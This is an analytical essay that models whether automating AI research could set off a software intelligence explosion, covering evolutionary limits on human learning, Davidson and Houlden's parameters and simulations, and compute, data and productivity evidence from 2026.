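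Whether human intelligence is at equilibrium matters less to the dispute about AI than it seems, because an equilibrium isn't the same as an optimum. If harmful mutations hold the average down, a brain without them would be better than any that now exists, even though selection will never produce it. If useful variants are still spreading, a brain with all of them would also be better. So Noosphere89 may be right that human learning can improve, even if humans are at equilibrium. But the thirteen orders of magnitude depend on how large that improvement can be.

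### Converting IQ into computation

Davidson and Houlden roughly equate each doubling of computation with 30 IQ points, so 100 points is worth about one order of magnitude (OOM) of computation. They think that combining all the best mutations, and making more changes of the same kind, might produce a person more than 100 points above today's level. On the same conversion, even a rise in IQ from 70 to 100 over the past 10,000 years would be worth only 0.3 OOMs.

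Eight orders of magnitude would take about 800 IQ points. No two people differ by that much, and IQ tests couldn't measure such a gap. An IQ score ranks a person against the population, with 15 points equal to one standard deviation. We know what it means for one person to score 30 points above another, but a score of 200 has no clear meaning, and a score of 900 has no meaning at all. Tests become unreliable somewhere above 140 and don't go past about 160.

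The 30 points are also uncertain. As a rough check, we can use the correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and mental ability. A brain one standard deviation larger than average has about 10% more volume, and the correlation predicts 6 extra IQ points. Doubling the volume takes a little over seven steps of 10%, which adds about 44 points. But people with larger brains may be cleverer for other reasons, such as better health in childhood, so the true effect of size could be much smaller. If so, each IQ point corresponds to more computation.

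| IQ points from doubling the computation | Value of 100 points | Points needed for eight OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 44 (brain size, if it explains the whole correlation) | 0.7 OOMs | 1,170 |
| 30 (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.0 OOM | 800 |
| 20 | 1.5 OOMs | 530 |
| 10 | 3.0 OOMs | 270 |
| 4 | 7.5 OOMs | 110 |

If 100 points were equivalent to eight orders of magnitude of computation, each doubling would add less than four points. Brain size would then hardly matter, which is difficult to reconcile with how much energy our ancestors devoted to larger brains.

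Noosphere89 guessed that chimpanzees are one or two OOMs below humans in effective computation. Humans' larger brains would account for about half an OOM, and their better way of learning or longer childhood would account for the rest. The guess isn't based on measurements. But if it is about right, all of evolution's changes to the human brain over some seven million years added one or two OOMs. It would be surprising if the variants still spreading at the end of that period were worth eight OOMs.

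One participant in the gene-editing discussion claimed that the human gene pool contains well over a thousand IQ points' worth of variants, which seems to point the other way. By Davidson and Houlden's conversion, a thousand points would be ten OOMs. But that total assumes that every variant keeps its full effect when one person has all of them. A statistician who criticised the gene-editing proposal showed why this matters by supposing that each of five variants either adds one point to an IQ of 100 or multiplies it by 1.01. The result is 105 or 105.1, so the two rules are hard to tell apart in data on living people. With 500 variants, the first rule gives 600 and the second gives more than 14,000. The effects could just as well stop adding up much sooner, for example if many of the variants enlarge the same part of the brain and the skull has no more room. The statistician also guessed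 that two-thirds of the apparent effects aren't causal.

The same critic still thought very large gains might be possible, because breeders have made farm chickens about 40 standard deviations larger since the 1950s. Forty standard deviations of IQ would be 600 points, or six orders of magnitude. The chickens show that selection can take a trait far outside its original range. But a bigger chicken also eats more, and a cleverer brain is a more efficient learner only if it doesn't need proportionally more computation. Breeders could also let other traits get worse, and we don't know what would have to get worse to make a brain 40 standard deviations better.

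Evolutionary disequilibrium directly supports only one gain in Davidson and Houlden's list, the 0.5 to 1 OOM from human variation. It might also support some of the 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs from a better learning algorithm, if selection hasn't had time to find one. The two gains total 1 to 2.5 OOMs. That is enough to raise a limit of one or two OOMs considerably, but most of the eight OOMs would still have to come from better data, freedom from the brain's physical constraints, and algorithms that further selection would never have produced. Even a person with every useful genetic variant would still have slow nerve cells and only one lifetime of experience to learn from.

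## Turning the estimate into a forecast of an intelligence explosion

Davidson and Houlden model AI progress using four inputs, one of which is how far software is from its limits. Their forecast begins when a company deploys ASARA, the fully automated AI researcher, and they assume the company's hardware stays fixed from then on. If evolution has left human learning close to the limit, the feedback loop between better software and better AI researchers will run out of possible improvements sooner. How much that changes the forecast depends on the other three inputs.

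| Input | What it measures | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | How many times faster software improves once ASARA takes over | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software R&D, r | How many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | How many times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
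| Distance to the limits | Years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The distance is the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) between ASARA and human learning plus the 4 to 10 OOMs beyond human learning, with each OOM counted as one year.

### Where the other inputs come from

Software progress initially speeds up by much less than the increase in labour. With 30 copies of each researcher working at 30 times the speed, the company has 900 times as much labour. But researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of one another's work, and they all share the same chips for their experiments. In a simple economic model, having 30 times as many researchers makes software improve 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast. Having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a total of about 15. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers range from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden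 chose a median of 8 to be conservative. They also warn that weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements by then.

The exponent of 0.3 in that calculation is p, so doubling the number of AI researchers makes software improve 1.23 (2^0.3) times as fast. Davidson and Houlden admit they know of no good evidence about how much researchers working in parallel hinder one another.

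The method for estimating r comes from Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which compares how fast software improves with how fast the number of researchers grows. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision and adjust it five times.

| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
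| Count the extra ability that more efficient training makes possible | 2.8 |
| Add gains from post-training | 4 |
| Allow for experiments that no longer get more compute each year | 3 |
| Allow for hardware that no longer reaches new scales | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns that worsen before ASARA arrives | 1.2 |

The adjustments nearly triple the starting figure and then cut it by 70%. The result is close to 1, the dividing line between acceleration and slowdown, so fairly small changes to these guesses would reverse the median forecast. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds suggestive evidence that r is above 1 but argues that the data are weak and the models misspecified.

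### When progress stops accelerating

Before ASARA, software doubles every three months by Davidson and Houlden's count. An eightfold speed-up reduces that to about 11 days. From then on, each doubling changes the time that the next one takes:

Next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

At the median values, the multiplier is 2^−0.05, or 0.966, so each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the one before. If r stayed at 1.2 forever, the doubling times would add up to a finite total, and software would become infinitely good after 11 months. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by making r fall steadily to zero at the limit. If r₀ is the starting value and x is the share of the distance already covered, then:

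r = r₀ × (1 − x)

Acceleration ends when r falls to 1, which happens at:

x = 1 − 1/r₀

If r starts at the median of 1.2, progress accelerates for one-sixth of the distance. If r starts at 3.6, the top of the range, progress accelerates for 72% of the distance. If r starts at 1 or below, progress never accelerates.

The straight-line fall in r is an assumption. Davidson and Houlden say r could instead stay near its starting value until software is within one order of magnitude of the limit. It could also fall much earlier, for example if most of the remaining improvements required enormous experiments.

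### Near and distant limits

They mainly ask how likely the explosion is to fit three years of AI progress into one. They attribute half of recent progress to software and half to growing compute. If compute is fixed, all progress has to come from software, so a year's worth of overall progress takes eight software doublings instead of four, and three years' worth takes 24.

The paper is inconsistent about how many doublings remain before the limit. A footnote converts the distance to the limit from years of progress into doublings at four a year, which puts the limit 24, 44 or 64 doublings away. But the paper also gives an 18% probability to ten years of overall progress in one year. That would take 80 doublings, at eight a year, which is more than the farthest limit allows. Converting the distance at eight doublings a year as well would remove the contradiction. The table shows the results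 of the published formula under both conversions, with the other inputs at their medians. It also includes a distance of four years, which would remain if human learning were already at the limit and ASARA were four OOMs behind it.

| Distance to the limit | Time to 24 doublings, at 4 doublings a year | Time to 24 doublings, at 8 doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Never (the limit is 16 doublings away) | 16.5 months (32 doublings away) |
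| 6 years | 34 years (24 doublings away) | 9.3 months (48 doublings away) |
| 11 years | 10.0 months (44 doublings away) | 7.3 months (88 doublings away) |
| 16 years | 8.0 months (64 doublings away) | 6.9 months (128 doublings away) |

Moving the limit from 11 years to 16 shortens the time by two months at most, and removing it would shorten the time only to 6.2 months. Most of the speed in the median case comes from the initial jump, since 24 doublings at eight times the old pace would take nine months even without further acceleration. If the limit is 44 doublings away, software progress stops accelerating in less than three months, when it is only about 16% faster than at the start.

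A nearby limit has a much larger effect, because r falls quickly. If the limit is 24 doublings away, software completes about 19 of them in the first year, equal to 2.4 years of overall progress, but the last doubling takes 27 years. The same forecast can therefore include a dramatic first year and still miss the three-year mark by decades. The conversion also matters a lot, since putting the limit 48 doublings away cuts the total time from 34 years to 9.3 months.

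### The full simulation

Davidson and Houlden drew many combinations of the four inputs at random from their ranges and recorded how often progress reached each mark.

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They regard only the first digit of each probability as meaningful, so they report about a 60% chance of three years of AI progress in one year and about a 20% chance of ten. GPT-2 came out three years before the first ChatGPT, which came out three years before OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Thirty years of progress in one year would take about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement or a new paradigm that doesn't depend on effective compute.

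After correcting the sum of the high guesses, Davidson reran the simulation with an upper bound of 16 orders of magnitude beyond human learning instead of 10. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points, and the chance of more than 15 years of progress in four months rose from roughly zero to 10%. Ten years of progress in one year requires a doubling every four or five days on average, so progress must be very fast and the limit must be far enough away not to interrupt it.

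A tight bound would change the forecast more than a generous one, as the four-year row of the table suggests. If evolution has already brought human learning to the limit, three years of progress takes at least 16 months at the median values, or never happens. A tight bound would also lower r. The last adjustment to r assumes that software is about ten OOMs from its limits and will advance three of them by 2030, so it cuts r by 30% from 1.7. If the limits were only five OOMs away, the same calculation would cut r by 60%, to 0.7, and progress would slow down from the start.

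All of these probabilities are conditional on ASARA being developed, and they don't indicate when that will happen. Davidson and Houlden expect the first such system to learn far less efficiently than a person, so a proof that human learning can't be improved wouldn't delay it. The date depends on how quickly companies automate research with the methods and data they have.

In one variant, Davidson and Houlden start from current AI systems, which speed up software progress by 10%, and let the effect grow over five years. The chance of three years of progress in one year is then 59%, about the same as before, while the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. They suspect this is because the variant uses a higher r and a more distant limit, to include the progress made on the way to ASARA.

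### Compute for experiments

An explosion could also stop long before it reached the limit, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Davidson and Houlden set it at 1 for labour and compute, which means enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that the true elasticity is probably lower. They say that at 0.7, a software explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

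Lowering the elasticity from 1 to 0.7 has a large effect. If labour and compute start out equally important, multiplying labour by 900 raises research effort 30-fold with an elasticity of 1. With 0.7, research effort can never exceed about five times its starting level, however much labour the company adds. With Davidson and Houlden's median values for everything else, software would then improve at most 2.6 times as fast as before ASARA. Progress would return to its old pace after fewer than six doublings, because improvements get harder to find. By their conversion, six doublings correspond to roughly an eightfold gain in training efficiency, which agrees with Erdil and Barnett's claim.

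But the 0.7 is an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research. Of the software fields they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how well labour can replace them. AI researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* thought they would make progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which suggests that labour can replace a good deal of it. However, a tenfold cut in compute is a much smaller change than 900 times as much labour on the same chips.

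Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company could run more experiments on the same hardware. This argument works well for experiments that train a model to a given level of ability. It is weaker if researchers have to test ideas at the full scale of the newest model, because the company will probably use its efficiency gains to make that model more capable instead of training it with less compute.

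Some improvements may also work only in larger training runs. In a 2026 article on data bottlenecks, Forethought says software might improve half as fast if training compute stopped growing, which would halve r and could well prevent an explosion. Davidson and Houlden had already reduced r from 3 to 1.7 to account for this, so halving their final figure of 1.2 would count much of this effect twice.

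Their reduction may still be too small. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, perhaps only 37% of the progress since 2012, on a logarithmic scale, would remain without growing budgets (a 20-fold gain instead of 3,360-fold). Multiplying the 3 by that share, and then making the same proportional allowance for worsening returns, gives an r of about 0.8. This extrapolates from small experiments on one kind of model, but it is enough to move the median forecast from above 1 to below it.

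### Time to train new models

Software can't double every few days if each improvement has to wait months for a new model to finish training. Companies can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training instead of training a better model. In another variant of the model, Davidson and Houlden assume that the length of a training run has to halve each time the pace of progress doubles, and that each halving uses up one doubling of software.

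Suppose progress would normally become twice as fast after five doublings. If the company spends one doubling on faster training, reaching that speed takes six. This variant changes each probability by no more than two percentage points, partly because progress in the median case accelerates so little that training seldom has to be shortened much. The variant also doesn't change the initial speed-up, since Davidson and Houlden say their estimate of it already includes training time. If they underestimated the delay from training, the explosion would be slower from the start.

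### Whether AI can learn from its own discoveries

Dwarkesh Patel doubts that AI systems can automate research without a better way of learning. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argues that models have improved mainly because companies gave them more and better data. As evidence, he cites an Epoch AI finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can collect data from a model's public answers, but they can't see the tricks used to train it. He reasons that catching up would take longer if those tricks mattered most.

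According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers make learning more efficient. He asks whether systems that need so much data can do the research needed to achieve human-like learning, and leaves the answer to a later essay.

Forethought argues that they probably can, although a lack of data would slow them down in two ways. AI systems learn today's techniques from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people wrote. When AI invents a successor to the Transformer, no such material will exist for the new design, so AI may understand it less well than it understands the Transformer. AI could write the material itself, but that would take time and compute.

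Data quality is the other difficulty. Companies have improved their data largely by drawing on what human experts already know. Once AI is better than those experts, it has to create better examples itself, by thinking for longer or practising on problems whose answers it can check.

Forethought expects these difficulties to slow every step, but still expects each step to be faster than the last. For example, AI that would otherwise have taken four months to become somewhat superhuman and one more month to become superintelligent might take six months and then one and a half. Forethought would be surprised if these difficulties made the explosion take more than twice as long.

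Even a delay of that size would matter for the forecast. Doubling the time is equivalent to halving the initial speed-up, so the chance of making three years of progress in one year would fall to the original chance of making it in six months. That chance lies between the original forecast's 41% for four months and 57% for a year. In the median case with the limit 44 doublings away, three years of progress would take 20 months instead of ten.

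The argument also requires the handicap to stay the same at every step. If AI's discoveries become harder to teach as they move further from anything people have written, the handicap will grow and r will fall. In Patel and Han's experiments, better text accounted for about two-thirds of the efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale, so the returns measured so far may depend heavily on a stock of human writing that can't keep supplying improvements. Forethought accepts that much of past software progress may have come from better data. It answers that in many fields the data is already close to the best that human experts can produce, and progress there may not have slowed.

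One reader of the article suggested that acceleration might be impossible until AI learns roughly as efficiently as people do, because good researchers have to keep updating their judgement about which ideas are promising, and a fast-changing field gives them few examples to learn from. The evolutionary argument would then matter more. If machines had to close most of the gap with people before the explosion began, nearly all the remaining improvement would have to come from surpassing human learning, where critics say evolution has left no room. But the reader meant data efficiency, and a machine could match people in that while still using far more computation.

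Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion inside AI companies would spread to other work, because learning algorithms transfer between fields much better than trained models do. AlphaZero used the same algorithm to master chess and Go, although a network trained on one can't play the other. People likewise do physics with a learning algorithm that evolved for hunting on the savannah. With an efficient algorithm, an AI company would need only a modest amount of data about each job. A thousand people recording their work for four months would supply about 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year, but acknowledges that companies may refuse to share their data.

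### Signs of feedback in 2026

AI companies already use AI in their research, so economists can look for the feedback before ASARA exists. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. In the form they compare with data, the condition is:

Return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of software on AI ability > 1

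The return to research plays the same role as r. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and estimate the last term at about 6.5, which means that making software ten times as efficient raises the index by about 15 points. By their estimates, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so the feedback is roughly three-fifths as strong as needed.

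The threshold is sensitive to how fast software has been improving. A threshold of 15% implies a return to research of about 1, which would be the return if software efficiency and research inputs both grew threefold a year. Anson Ho guesses that software improves tenfold a year once post-training is included. If inputs still grow threefold, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, below the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for today. So uncertainty about past progress alone could reverse their conclusion.

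The 9% also describes AI systems that help people with parts of their work, whereas Davidson and Houlden's r applies once AI does all of it. Weak feedback now is therefore limited evidence about what would happen after ASARA, and Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback has been getting stronger. Two of them call the calibration very loose in a research note from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They add that the evidence for any one bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

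Much of the evidence comes from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is already speeding up the company's work, but that it can't yet design and develop its successor on its own. Cunningham and colleagues collect several measurements:

| Measurement | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Technical workers' own estimates of their productivity, in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times |
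| Self-reported productivity in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | About 8 times |

None of these figures measures research progress. People can misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and eight times as much code may contain far less than eight times as many useful ideas. Even if AI made researchers four times as productive, Davidson and Houlden's median values imply that software would improve only 1.5 to 2 times as fast, because experiments would still need compute. That speedup is at or just below the bottom of their range for ASARA.

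AI systems also help much more with some parts of research than with others. In companies' own tests in 2026, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but failed most complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues think such unevenness could produce growth spurts that soon end. Suppose training consists of two steps that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computation, training would still need half as much as before. Some kinds of improvement are also limited. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, using the rest can make it at most twice as fast.

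Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts more general friction. It argues that as a company applies more AI agents and computing power to a problem, more of their work will be repetition and waste, so progress will be closer to linear than explosive. In Davidson and Houlden's terms, p and r would both be low.

An experiment could narrow these disagreements. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare how much progress they make. This would show how well one can replace the other. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to infer this from price changes, but their results were inconclusive. The experiment would be expensive, but a company could use AI systems in place of some of the extra staff. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would advance with twice as many researchers,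 with twice as much compute, and with both.
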